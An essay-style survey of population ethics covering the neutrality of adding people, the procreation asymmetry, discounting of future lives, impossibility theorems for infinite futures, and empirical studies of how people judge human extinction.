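Q is not worse than P, because it only adds a child whose welfare is in the neutral range. R is better than Q, because the child gains 3, Ben loses only 1, and welfare is more equal. If R were worse than P, Q would be worse than P too, so R is not worse than P. But moving from P to R harms Ben and adds a child at welfare level 8, and a harm combined with a neutral addition should make things worse. The child's existence has offset Ben's loss, although it isn't supposed to count as a good.

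Broome expected global warming to kill tens of millions of people and to raise or lower the number of people born for the indefinite future. If those added or missing lives are greedily neutral, they may well cancel the badness of the deaths, and global warming would not be bad. Broome finds that absurd and concludes that there is only one neutral level of wellbeing.

Rabinowicz replies that the objection relies on two meanings of "neutral". Something that leaves the value of the world unchanged could not cancel a harm. But the intuition was only that an extra person makes the world neither better nor worse, which is compatible with cancelling a harm. He adds that Broome's own theory has a similar problem. It works like a critical-level theory in which the critical level, Broome's neutral level, is vague. Suppose two people with welfare levels of 30 and 40 both fall to 3, while a hundred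 new people come into existence at 3. If the neutral level is 1, the value of the world rises from 68 to 204. If it is 3, the value falls from 64 to 0. If the level could be either, it is indeterminate whether the change is bad, and someone deciding what to do is no better off than with incommensurability.

Rabinowicz seems right about this, but his version of neutrality is much less useful than the original. Economists could safely ignore the descendants of crash survivors only if those lives didn't affect how outcomes compare, and on his view they can affect it a great deal.

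It is also odd that one more life should be incommensurable with anything. Sartre's student had to weigh patriotism against love for his mother, whereas a world with an extra person just has more of whatever makes people valuable. Rabinowicz answers by analysing "better" in terms of preference. One outcome is better than another if people ought to prefer it, and two outcomes are on a par if people may prefer either. So one person may prefer the world with the child at 5 and another the world without her, without either making a mistake, though both ought to prefer 8 to 5.

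A more technical objection is that the neutral range surely has blurred edges, which would leave it no clear middle. Broome's argument for this assumed that if it is unclear whether one thing is better than another, it is also unclear whether the second is better than the first. The philosopher Erik Carlson found counterexamples to this assumption. Suppose two philosophers are equally good in every respect except that one is a better speaker, and it is unclear whether speaking well is part of being a good philosopher. Then it is unclear whether the better speaker is the better philosopher, but clear that the other is not. According to Rabinowicz, Broome acknowledged the strength of this criticism in a late footnote to his book on the subject.

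Another repair makes the ranking depend on which options are available. If the couple can only choose between no child and a child at 5, the two are equally good. If they could also give that child a life at 8, having her at 5 becomes the worst of the three. We can then no longer infer that a child at 5 is as good as a child at 8 because each is as good as no child, since those two equalities hold in different choices. The drawback is that whether a child at 5 is as good as no child depends on a third option that the couple may not intend to take.

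Broome suggests treating neutrality as a claim about duty rather than goodness. Having a happy child might make the world better, but the couple would still do nothing wrong by remaining childless. This preserves much of what people care about in Narveson's slogan, but it doesn't help determine which of two futures is better.

### Experiments on adding a person

Philosophers who defend the asymmetry often rely on its being intuitive, so it matters how many people share the intuition. *The Asymmetry of population ethics* (Spears, 2019) describes experiments about a happy family with two children, in which the parents couldn't decide whether to have a third. Participants classified possible facts about the new child, such as its being especially good at sports, as an ethical reason for having the child, a reason against, or irrelevant. In two versions, with 232 and 186 participants, nearly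 75 per cent counted a very happy life as a reason for having the child and a very unhappy life as a reason against. Only 12.5 per cent in the first version and 15.1 per cent in the second gave the answers that fit the strict asymmetry, counting the unhappy life as a reason against and the happy life as irrelevant.

These answers may not show that participants saw the child's happiness itself as a reason to have her. In *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, Aaron (2022) points out that a happy child would probably also bring joy to her family, and that some participants may have had religious reasons. The undecided parents may also have feared that the child would be ill or miserable, and learning that she will be happy removes that fear. Or her happiness might be what he calls a dampener, which weakens the reasons against having a child without being a reason for it.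 A participant who thought any of these things would probably have ticked "reason in favour", because the other two boxes fitted even worse.

Aaron also points to two further experiments, with 239 and 264 participants, in which Spears varied the child's quality of life from 0 to 10. As the quality of life rose, more people counted it in favour of having the child, but even at 10 only about 47 per cent did. In the first experiment, the proportion was about 56 per cent among people who had just answered some trick arithmetic questions, meant to encourage careful thought, and 38 per cent among the others. So the figure of nearly 75 per cent depends heavily on how the researcher asks the question.

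In *Reply to Aaron*, Spears (2022) agrees that the true proportion is almost certainly not a number in his paper. But he asks whether the asymmetry can be an intuition at all if isolating it takes so much philosophy, which is a good question for philosophers who treat it as common sense. He goes too far when he adds that the asymmetry has only its alleged intuitiveness in its favour. Aaron said only that several defences of it rely on that intuitiveness, and dampeners are part of an attempt to explain the asymmetry.

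Caviola and colleagues asked about adding a person to a world, without reference to a family. In Study 2a, 157 participants imagined a world of one million people, all at level 0 on the scale from −100 to +100. They rated how much better or worse the world would be with one more person in it, from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better). Each participant considered a new person at 0, one at +100 and one at −100. In Study 2b, each of 369 participants considered adding either a happy or an unhappy person, and then a neutral one, to a world that was either empty or held 10 billion people at level 0.

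| World before the addition | Person at +100 | Person at 0 | Person at −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million people (Study 2a) | 5.06 | 4.23 | 3.08 |
| Empty (Study 2b) | 5.64 | 4.25 | 2.38 |
| 10 billion people (Study 2b) | 4.74 | 4.04 | 3.14 |

On average, participants thought that the happy person made the world better by about as much as the unhappy person made it worse. The researchers had predicted that the unhappy person would matter more, but found no significant difference in either study. The empty world is an especially informative case because it has no parents or neighbours for the new person to benefit. Adding either person mattered more there than in the full world. On the total view, the addition should matter equally in both worlds, but a person at +100 sets the average of an empty world at 100 and raises the average of the full one by only about a hundred-millionth of a point.

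These results are stronger evidence against the asymmetry than against Broome's neutral range. The instructions described +100 as the best bliss imaginable, and Broome never insisted that adding such a life was neutral. The scale is also a problem because its midpoint was "equally good", the one reading of neutrality that his argument refutes, so someone who thought the two worlds incommensurable had no obvious answer to give.

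However, a question at the end of Study 3d avoids both difficulties. Participants rated how good or bad it is for new happy people to come into existence if they are less happy than the current average, on a scale with "neither good nor bad" at its midpoint. Those who had considered happy populations gave an average answer of 4.85, again on the positive side. The same people had tended to prefer a civilisation of 1,000 people at +100 to one that also had another 1,000 at +10, so they seem to have valued moderately happy lives more in principle than in particular cases.

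### Why the studies disagree about suffering

In the first three of the nine studies, participants wanted roughly one and a half to three happy people for each unhappy one. If suffering counts for that much more, they should have judged that adding a person at −100 does more harm than adding one at +100 does good. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people judge a change to a population differently from a whole population. A person can believe without contradiction that one more happy life is good and that a world with many sufferers needs a large happy majority.

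Study 3a somewhat supports this. Its civilisations were either entirely happy or entirely unhappy. When participants compared the smallest ones, they preferred a larger happy civilisation to a smaller one about as strongly as they preferred a smaller unhappy civilisation to a larger one. So with small numbers, participants gave suffering extra weight only when happiness had to make up for suffering in the same world. They asked for the same proportion of happiness to suffering within a single life, so the explanation can't simply be that people object to one person's happiness making up for another's pain.

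*Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (Bruers, 2025) offers a simpler explanation. The first three studies asked what share of people must be happy for a world to be positive overall, but not what share must be unhappy for it to be negative. Suppose a participant calls a world positive once 62 per cent are happy, negative once 62 per cent are unhappy, and neither in between. That participant weighs happiness and suffering equally, but their answer to the original question would suggest that they give suffering more weight. Asking both questions would test this explanation. Reinstein searched for studies following up this work and found none.

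The symmetry in Study 2 might also be less exact than it looks. The researchers did not preregister either experiment, and they chose the sample sizes by rough approximation. The Unjournal's anonymous *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025) questions null results from samples that may have been too small, and suggests that the studies might force people into a utilitarian framework they don't share. Study 2b partly answers the second concern, because participants could say that the question made no sense to them or that they didn't know, and fewer than 2 per cent did so. But this doesn't show whether participants had a settled view before they were asked.

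Bruers has only "weak confidence" that people reject neutrality and the asymmetry, because he expects their answers to depend on which populations are available to choose from. Study 2 offered only two populations, one with the extra person and one without. He thinks people might hold the asymmetry more strongly, especially after reflection, in a choice where adding happy people led towards the repugnant conclusion. That is plausible, since participants in Study 3d changed their answers between the general question and the particular cases, but nobody has tested it.

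Judgements about acts may differ again, as the preliminary button studies suggested. In one of them, the median answer of 172 participants was 1,000 happy people for ten who generally suffer, according to a comment on *The psychology of population ethics*. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people might consider it forbidden to create an unhappy person, and good but optional to create a happy one. On that view, the asymmetry would roughly hold for duties but not for the value of outcomes.

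Caviola and colleagues warn against drawing moral conclusions directly from untutored answers, some of which seem unreasonable to them. They hope psychology can help identify which intuitions come from unreliable ways of thinking. That would be useful, but so far they have shown only that the intuitions conflict, and we can't tell from that which ones are mistaken.

### What depends on the answer

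Suppose ten billion people live in each century for the next million years. That makes 100 trillion lives, or about 12,500 for every person alive today. If those lives are mostly happy and creating happy lives makes the world better, their absence would be by far the greatest loss from human extinction. If creating happy lives is neutral, the only loss of welfare is what people already alive would lose. If everyone became infertile but lived to an old age, that loss might be fairly small, although a person could still regret the end of art and knowledge for their own sake.

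The asymmetry can even seem to imply that extinction would be better than survival. If one in a hundred of those future lives would be miserable, survival adds a trillion miserable lives, and the 99 trillion happy ones add no value to offset them. Caviola and colleagues report that some philosophers have made this argument and others dispute it.

Under greedy neutrality, extinction might be neither better nor worse than survival, even if everyone now alive died violently, because the absence of so many future lives could cancel the badness of those deaths. With a single neutral level, whether survival is better depends on where that level lies. If future lives have an average welfare of 5, they are worth 100 trillion units when the neutral level is 4 and minus 100 trillion when it is 6.

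Caviola and colleagues think their findings suggest that many people, especially after careful reflection, may support a broadly totalist position, on which vast numbers of happy people would be extremely desirable. Study 2 supports only part of this. Its participants welcomed adding one very happy person to a world of 10 billion, but participants in Study 3a slightly preferred a world of one billion happy people to one of ten billion. Multiplying the value participants placed on one extra happy life by 100 trillion would therefore misrepresent their views.

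## Whether later lives count for less

The 100 trillion lives of the next million years matter far less if welfare counts for less merely because it comes later. Suppose 100 million lives begin each year, and we divide each life's weight by 1.01 for every year until it begins. The 100 trillion lives together then count for about as much as ten billion lives beginning today. At this rate of 1 per cent a year, one death now is as bad as about 145 deaths 500 years from now. At 5 per cent, it is as bad as 39 billion.

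Pure time preference means counting later lives for less simply because they come later. People who discount the future are often allowing for uncertainty instead, as Sidgwick did. An engineer might halve the value of the lives a flood barrier would save in 2100 because it has only an even chance of still standing by then. She would count those lives in full if she knew the barrier would hold. Parfit pointed out that a fixed yearly rate is a poor way to allow for uncertainty, because some distant effects are easier to predict than some near ones. For example, we can be more certain that nuclear waste will still be radioactive in a thousand years than we can be about next year's oil price.

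Growing wealth is a different reason again. An extra $1,000 will do less for people in 2100 if they are much richer than we are, so it makes sense to discount money even if we don't discount welfare. Economists put the two together in a formula named after the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the yearly discount rate for consumption, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the benefit of one more dollar. δ is pure time preference. Greaves, who has also surveyed the debate over discounting, treats δ, η and uncertainty separately, since someone can reject δ and accept the other two.

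The economists William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern disagreed about how fast to cut greenhouse gas emissions, largely because they discounted the future differently. Nordhaus set δ at 1.5 per cent and Stern at 0.1 per cent. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and η is 1, preventing $1 million of damage a century from now is worth about $32,000 today at Nordhaus's δ and $125,000 at Stern's. Stern meant his 0.1 per cent to represent the yearly risk of human extinction, not time preference.

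### The case for treating generations alike

Ramsey himself thought δ should be zero. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), he wrote that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". This explains why people discount more than it argues against doing so. Sidgwick argued that the date of someone's happiness cannot affect its value, and Parfit supported this view by comparing time with space. If I shoot an arrow into a distant wood and wound somebody I should have known might be there, the distance does not excuse me, and Parfit thought a delay of a hundred years before the harm would not excuse me either.

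Nordhaus complained that Stern's impartiality came from the British utilitarian tradition, "with all of the controversies and baggage". But John Rawls, perhaps the best-known critic of utilitarianism in the twentieth century, also rejected pure time preference. The political philosopher Simon Caney rejects it too, arguing that when a person lives doesn't make them more deserving or their needs less pressing.

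Discounting also disadvantages younger people who are already alive. Crooked Timber's *"Future generations" are already here* (2012) considers a family whose generations are 25 years apart. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the grandparents' lifetime welfare counts for twice as much as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's, even though all of them may be alive at the same time.

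Economists have mostly defended time preference by pointing to the sacrifices that impartiality would demand. Without time preference, a small benefit that lasts forever can justify almost any sacrifice now, and the economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that the present generation might have to save at least two thirds of its income. He found that unacceptable. Parfit replied that if we believe no generation has to sacrifice more than a certain amount, we should say so rather than pretend that later suffering is less bad. This seems right to me, because a discount rate is a clumsy way to limit sacrifice. It would also excuse us from preventing a distant catastrophe even when doing so required almost no sacrifice.

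### Favouring one's own descendants

Parfit's comparison of distance in time with distance in space is more convincing for harming people than for helping them. Few of us think we may wound a stranger because he is far away, but many think we may help our neighbours first. The best argument for time preference builds on this view about helping, and even Stern accepted that it had some force.

Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, argues that equal moral status is compatible with unequal concern. He grants that nobody has a lower status for being born later, but he also cares more about his wife than about anyone else, without thinking that other people have a lower status. The next generation are our children (or nephews and nieces), the one after that our grandchildren, and common-sense morality lets us care less about more distant relatives. He calls this "discounting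 for kinship", in which date of birth matters only as a proxy for how closely someone is related to us.

The first of Parfit's two objections was that special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harms. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. Many people would turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but not if the one were their own child.

Parfit's second objection was that kinship gives our descendants extra weight, on top of the concern we owe to everyone. As the relationship fades, that extra weight should shrink to nothing, but our descendants should never count for less than strangers do. A constant yearly discount rate eventually makes them count for less. Mogensen accepts the point and lets the rate fall over time. Economists usually object that a falling rate makes a society reverse its own plans as the years pass. Mogensen answers that the society's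 members in 2100 will be different people, with different children to care about, so they have no duty to agree with us.

The rule still limits how steeply we can discount later lives. Discounting at 1.5 per cent a year for 500 years would make one of us count for as much as 1,710 of our descendants. Under the rule, those descendants can't count for less than strangers alive today, so one of us would also have to count for at least 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen considers this an excessive degree of clan loyalty.

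Kinship also seems to give a Swede no reason to prefer poor people in Bangladesh today to poor people in Bangladesh in 2200, since she is equally unrelated to both. Mogensen answers that some decisions, such as those about climate change, belong to humanity as a whole. He imagines two mothers who can save two of three drowning people only by acting together. One is the first mother's son, another is the second mother's daughter, and the third is a stranger to both. Neither mother has a reason of her own to care more about the other's child than about the stranger, but together they have most reason to save their two children. Similarly, humanity together may have reason to favour the next generation, which consists entirely of its children. Mogensen leaves open what "humanity together" is and how its reasons bind individuals.

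Even if the argument from kinship works, it is about what we may do, or sometimes must do, and not about which future is better. People in 2500 will have the same kind of reason to favour their own children, and one ranking of outcomes can't favour both their children and ours. Someone could defend favouring humans over other species in a similar way. Kinship also doesn't make the far future negligible. Mogensen thinks a descendant's welfare should plausibly never count for less than a five-hundredth of ours. At that weight, 100 trillion lives count for as much as 200 billion lives today, or 25 times the present population.

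### Lives now against lives later

Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, asked about 3,000 American households to make such trades in three telephone surveys, one in Maryland, one around Washington and one national. Respondents typically chose between two pollution programmes with the same cost, one saving 100 lives now and the other 200 lives in 25 years, and were told that the government could afford only one. A second question changed the number of later lives or, in the Washington survey, the delay.

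| Delay | Later lives worth one life now (median) | Implied discount rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 years | 44 | 3.8% |

The discount rate falls steeply as the delay grows. Had the five-year rate held for a century, one life now would have been worth about 20 million lives 100 years later. Responses also varied widely around the medians. When the delay was 100 years, 47 per cent preferred saving 100 people now to saving 7,000 later. At every delay, about 10 per cent chose the later programme even when it saved fewer people.

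Cropper and colleagues found it comforting that the public discounts lives at about the same rate as money, where the median rate was 20 per cent over five years. But the reasons people gave suggest that these rates reflect more than pure time preference. Of those in the Washington survey who always chose to save lives now, 31 per cent said that technology would provide ways to save people in the future, and another 15 per cent said that the future is uncertain. Nearly half therefore gave a reason that Sidgwick could have accepted. About 32 per cent said one should live day by day, which sounds more like pure time preference.

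In a 2003 study, the psychologist Shane Frederick tested how much people's answers depend on the way the question is asked. He gave 401 people different versions of the choice between saving lives now and saving lives later. According to *How to measure time preferences*, he compared seven formats. Some participants chose between two programmes, as Cropper's had done. Others filled in the number that would make two programmes equally good, a "matching" task that produced lower discount rates. Many of the formats showed no preference for the present generation. In one, most people said that a death from pollution next year and a death from pollution in a hundred years were equally bad.

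Rewording a question can greatly change how much people discount future money. Frederick and his colleague Daniel Read asked people how much in thirty years would be as good as $100 today, and the median answer was $10,000. When they asked how much today would be as good as $100 in thirty years, the median was $50. The first answer implies that a future dollar is worth a hundredth of a present one, while the second implies that it is worth half.

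Frederick described a study in a talk summarised in MIT World's *When I'm 64*. Participants could save 300 lives in their own generation, or 100 in each of their own, their children's and their grandchildren's generations. Eighty per cent chose to spread the lives out because it seemed fairer. This is evidence about fairness and only weak evidence of how much anybody discounts, although the result seems to point away from discounting altogether.

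Cropper's figure of 44 lives is therefore a poor estimate of how much less people value later lives. I wouldn't treat "equally bad" as the public's true view either, since people are likely to give that answer when asked to compare one death with one death. The two answers are also consistent if people think the deaths are equally bad but expect the later ones to be easier to prevent.

Surveys can remove some of that uncertainty by asking people to choose between imaginary buttons that save lives now or later. In SoGive's *How do you value lives in the far future versus lives today?* (2019), only 18 per cent of about 500 people would save one life today rather than 1,000 lives in 500 years. Anyone who consistently discounted future lives at Nordhaus's 1.5 per cent a year would have made the same choice as that 18 per cent. Some people seemed to prefer saving one future person to saving 1,000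 present ones, but according to the full write-up, *Older people may place less moral value on the far future*, the researchers couldn't tell whether these people meant it or had misread the question.

### Who cares about the far future

More recent studies mostly measure concern for future people rather than asking for an exchange rate between present and future lives. Stylianos Syropoulos, Kyle Fiore Law, Liane Young and others have developed questionnaires to identify longtermists, people who think protecting the far future is a key moral priority. *Why Do Longtermists Care about Protecting the Environment?* (Law, Syropoulos and Young, 2023) reports that longtermists make up about a quarter of large American samples and that, among 784 participants, they supported climate policies more than others did. A newer scale by Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) divides longtermist beliefs into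 two parts and treats utilitarianism as a related but distinct belief.

*Caring for present and future generations alike* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) used six studies with 4,032 participants to examine whether people who care about distant generations care less about their contemporaries. Concern for distant generations seems to be part of a wider concern that includes people alive today, at least among those who score high on the scale.

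Ordinary people readily express such concern too. In surveys from 34 countries described in *Responsibility to future generations* (2024), people cared about future generations even at some cost to present ones, and their age, gender and politics made almost no difference. The finding about age is surprising because both Cropper's team and SoGive found that older people put less weight on the future. In older European surveys that the same researchers examined, between 25 and 79 per cent of respondents expressed a responsibility to future generations. Some of those surveys offered a checklist of reasons, while in others the interviewer noted whether respondents mentioned future generations, so Frederick's lesson applies here too.

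*New study: Americans care more about future generations than we think* (Law and Syropoulos, 2026) reports that most Americans in both parties say they care about people living centuries from now but rarely mention it in conversation. Yet a preprint announced by Syropoulos (2025) found that people show less concern for future generations than for even the most neglected present-day groups, human or non-human. This held whether or not concern for one group left less for the others. The two findings are compatible if people care about future generations when asked but care more about nearly everyone else. Rarely thinking about people in the distant future is also different from giving them less weight, and it may affect how bad people judge extinction to be.

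Doubt about whether we can affect the far future complicates these results, as it did Cropper's. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) note that earlier research hadn't examined whether people favour the near term only because its outcomes are more certain. Rethink Priorities' *Longtermism summary* reports a small early survey in which putting present people first and doubting our influence over the future both helped to predict whether someone would rather work on present injustices than on the long-term future. Somebody who gives future lives full weight could still choose present injustices because they doubt we can influence the future.

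Syropoulos (2025), in *We asked over 8,700 people in 6 countries*, describes brief interventions that widened people's concern for future generations, and Syropoulos, Law and Young (2025), in *Longtermist education interventions increase concern for and action to protect future generations*, report an effect on behaviour as well. These results fit Ramsey's view that discounting comes from a weak imagination, but an exercise designed to raise concern would probably raise it even if he was wrong.

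Even in the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as they can and often worry about the far future, complete impartiality is a minority position. *Time preferences for impact in the EA community* surveyed 377 members on how they valued helping people at different times, leaving aside how hard it would be. The most popular answer, at 44 per cent, was rough indifference between helping someone today and someone indefinitely far in the future. The next most popular was to favour people alive now.

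### When the future has no end

Impartiality between generations raises a particular problem if the future is endless. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow observes that refusing to discount over an infinite period leads to conundrums in some economic models. Suppose the welfare of successive generations is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever, and we raise the second generation from 0 to 1. One generation gains and nobody loses, so the new world seems better. But both worlds have infinitely many generations at 1 and infinitely many at 0. We can therefore pair every generation in one world with a generation at the same level in the other, leaving none out. The new pattern reorders the old one, so anyone who thinks the order of generations never matters must call the two worlds equally good. Comparing total welfare doesn't help, because both totals are infinite.

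This reshuffling moves infinitely many generations, and an impartial person could reject that. The two best-known theorems on the subject assume only that a world stays exactly as good when two generations swap their levels of welfare, and that it becomes better when at least one generation gains and none loses. I'll call these the swapping rule and the gain rule.

The economist Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no complete, transitive ranking of endless worlds, with each generation's welfare between 0 and 1, can satisfy both rules and be continuous. Continuity means roughly that the ranking has no sudden jumps. Suppose a series of worlds approaches a final world, so that the largest difference in any generation's welfare shrinks to zero. If every world in the series is exactly as good as world X, the final world must be as good as X too.

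An example shows why the three conditions clash. Suppose the first generation has welfare 0, and the welfare levels of later generations include every fraction between 0 and 1, and 1 itself. Ten of the later generations are then at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Now suppose the first generation moves to 1 and each of those ten drops by 0.1. This only rearranges the same welfare levels among the eleven generations, so the world is exactly as good as before. No generation's welfare differs by more than 0.1 from a world in which the first generation rises to 1 and nobody else changes. Using a thousand later generations instead of ten reduces the largest difference to 0.001, and using more can make it as small as we like. By continuity, raising only the first generation to 1 leaves the world exactly as good, which contradicts the gain rule.

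In 2003 the economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped the continuity requirement and instead required a real-number score for every endless world, with higher scores for better worlds and the same score for equally good ones. They proved that no such scoring can obey both the swapping rule and the gain rule, even if each generation's welfare has only two possible levels.

The reason is that the scores would require more separate gaps than the number line can hold. Suppose we label each generation with a different fraction between 0 and 1, using every such fraction. For any number r between 0 and 1, let world r be the one where every generation with a label below r has welfare 1 and the rest have 0. Raising one more generation to 1 must increase the score, which leaves a gap between the old score and the new one. By the swapping rule, the gap is the same whichever generation we raise.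 If s is greater than r, world s has all of world r's happy generations and infinitely many more, so its score lies above r's gap. The gaps for different values of r therefore never overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as there are real numbers between 0 and 1, and Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that there are fewer.

Neither theorem rules out ranking endless worlds impartially. The economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings obeying both rules exist. His proof doesn't construct one, and later work by William Zame and Luc Lauwers shows that nobody can give an explicit formula for one. A person can also accept an incomplete ranking, in which raising one generation from 0 to 1 is an improvement but many other pairs of worlds are unranked.

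The theorems don't show that later lives count for less. A constant discount rate gives every such world a finite score and satisfies the gain rule and continuity, but it breaks the swapping rule by favouring earlier generations, which assumes an answer to the question at issue. If the number of generations is finite, however large, adding up their welfare satisfies every condition.

Extinction risk can keep the expected sum of future welfare finite without any time preference. If the risk is 0.1 per cent every year, as Stern assumed, humanity can expect to last about a thousand years. But if that risk halved every century, humanity would have a more than 80 per cent chance of lasting for ever, and the expected sum would be infinite again.

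## How bad people judge human extinction to be

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people agree that peace is the best of these outcomes and that the war with no survivors is the worst. Parfit asked whether the difference in badness is greater between peace and near-extinction or between near-extinction and extinction. He expected most people to choose the first, but he thought the second was far greater. Anyone who agrees with him judges extinction to be "uniquely bad".

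In a world of 8 billion people, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of them causes 6.4 billion deaths. Killing everyone causes another 1.6 billion deaths and also prevents every life that the survivors' descendants would have lived. If preventing a good life is as bad as a death, the additional loss from extinction is greater than the loss from the 80 per cent catastrophe once it includes more than 4.8 billion future lives. At 100 million births a year, that takes 48 years.

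Most estimates of humanity's future are far larger. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) quotes Bostrom's estimate of at least 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length, which he considers conservative. On that estimate, the second step is about 1.6 million times as bad as the first. The second step would still be worse if a forgone life counted for only one two-millionth as much as a death. If distant descendants count for a five-hundredth as much as we do, which Mogensen thought was plausibly the minimum, the second step is still about 3,000 times as bad.

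The first step can still be worse than the second under other assumptions. On the simplest version of the intuition of neutrality, forgone lives count for nothing, so the first step is four times as bad as the second. A steep discount rate has a similar effect. At 3 per cent a year, 100 million births a year forever count for less than 3.5 billion lives today, which is below the threshold.

Parfit's conclusion also requires the survivors to recover. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, supposes that the 80 million survivors of Parfit's war take a thousand years to rebuild the population, and that humanity then lasts for the rest of a billion years at 10 billion people. The war removes just under 8,000 billion years of human life, and extinction would remove over a million times more. But if an 80 per cent catastrophe left humanity permanently at a fifth of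 its former size, it would remove four fifths of all future lives as well as four fifths of present ones. The catastrophe would then be four times as bad as the further loss from extinction, however long the future is. Someone who doubts that civilisation would recover can therefore share Parfit's values but reject his conclusion.

### Testing Parfit's prediction

Most people think human extinction is bad when they consider it by itself. In the first study by Schubert and colleagues, 78 per cent of 183 Americans called it bad rather than not bad. Participants also rated how strongly they felt that it needs to be prevented, giving an average of 6.01 out of 7. They expected the future to be only slightly better than the present if humanity survives, and those who expected a better future tended to judge extinction worse (a correlation of 0.51). People who thought that a new happy person makes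 the world better were also more likely to call extinction bad, though this correlation was weaker (0.22).

The researchers then asked 1,251 British participants a version of Parfit's question. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations of its own, and didn't say what caused the catastrophe. They also lowered the death toll from 99 to 80 per cent to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and near-extinction or between near-extinction and extinction.

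Each participant saw one of five versions of the question. A control group read only that a catastrophe immediately kills 80 or 100 per cent of the world's population. A second group read about zebras dying instead of people, and a third about a catastrophe that made people sterile instead of killing them. The researchers expected the zebra and sterilisation versions to draw attention away from the immediate harm. A fourth group read the control version, but was also reminded to consider the long-term consequences and told that humanity could recover from near-extinction and go on to a long future. The last group read that if humanity survived, it would live for a very long time without war, crime or depression, after a period of recovery if 80 per cent had died.

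The researchers repeated all five versions with 855 Americans, and the first and last with 196 Oxford students. They also gave those two versions to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Existential risks are those that threaten to end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The table shows what percentage of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

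| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | Existential-risk supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people, but Schubert, in a blog post about the study, calls the judgement relatively unstable because a reminder changed many answers. The reminder contained nothing surprising, yet it raised the British figure by 27 percentage points. This suggests that many people in the control group hadn't considered the long term, rather than that they had considered it and given it no weight. Participants may also have taken the reminder as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted.

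The zebra result is harder to interpret. Schubert and colleagues think people feel less strongly for individual zebras than for individual humans, and so pay more attention to the loss of the species. However, many people value biodiversity for its own sake, and losing the last 20 per cent of zebras harms biodiversity more than losing the first 80 per cent. Someone could therefore find zebra extinction uniquely bad without caring about the welfare of future zebras.

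Questions about sterilisation come closer to testing how people value future lives, because nobody dies. On the total view, sterilising 80 per cent of people is much less bad than sterilising everyone, provided that the remaining fifth can rebuild the population. Fewer than half of the participants in either country agreed, and in the American sample the difference from the control group was not quite statistically significant. Those who disagreed may have been thinking of the billions of people who would want children and be unable to have them.

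The utopian version produced the largest change, but besides promising a complete recovery and a wonderful future, it said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. A participant who cared mostly about culture therefore had as much reason to switch as one who cared about the total number of happy lives. Of the British participants asked, 23 per cent still thought the first step was worse, and their answers are more informative. They had read that humanity would recover and flourish for a very long time, so doubts about the future can't easily explain their view. They may have given priority to people who already exist.

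All these percentages leave out people who gave an unexpected ranking, including 17 per cent of the British control group and 34 per cent of the Oxford one. If we count everybody, only 19 per cent of the British control group and 24 per cent of the Oxford one said extinction was both the worst outcome and uniquely bad.

Supporters of existential risk reduction judged extinction uniquely bad without being prompted. The researchers recruited them through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and social media groups on the subject, and suggest that this judgement may be a key motive for joining the cause. People could equally learn it after joining, since Parfit's argument is well known in those groups. The sample was small, with 28 answers to the second question in the control version and 37 in the utopian one.

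In both public samples, people who did better on puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The published odds ratios are 1.6 for Britain and 1.2 for the United States, but the British figure may be a misprint, because the coefficient beside it, 0.15, corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.16. The link was therefore probably weak in both countries. The researchers say only that careful thought could lead people towards Parfit's answer.

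Parfit's question is a poor test of impartiality. Someone who cares equally about all 8 billion people alive, and not at all about people who may never exist, will say that the first step is worse. So will someone who adds up welfare impartially but expects the future to be short or bad. A person who cares only about preserving the works of Bach and Shakespeare may find extinction uniquely bad without adding up any welfare.

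### A priority but not the first one

People can also believe that extinction would be terrible without wanting governments to put its prevention first. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) examined both attitudes in three surveys and two experiments. The surveys covered 185 Americans, 251 Americans and 143 people in China. In each, between 66 and 70 per cent said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, between 7 and 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said it would be neither. The earlier figure of 78 per cent came from a question that offered only "bad" and "not bad" as answers.

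The Americans most strongly endorsed three reasons why extinction would be bad: it would destroy all human progress, violate a duty to protect future generations, and cause pain to the people who died. They thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one but tended to call both bad.

The median American participant put the probability of human extinction at 5 per cent, close to the 6 per cent that 80 experts on extinction risk gave in another survey. The Chinese median was 15 per cent, though the two countries' estimates didn't differ significantly. These figures may depend heavily on how the question is worded, because in an older study only 3.1 per cent of participants expected extinction within a hundred years.

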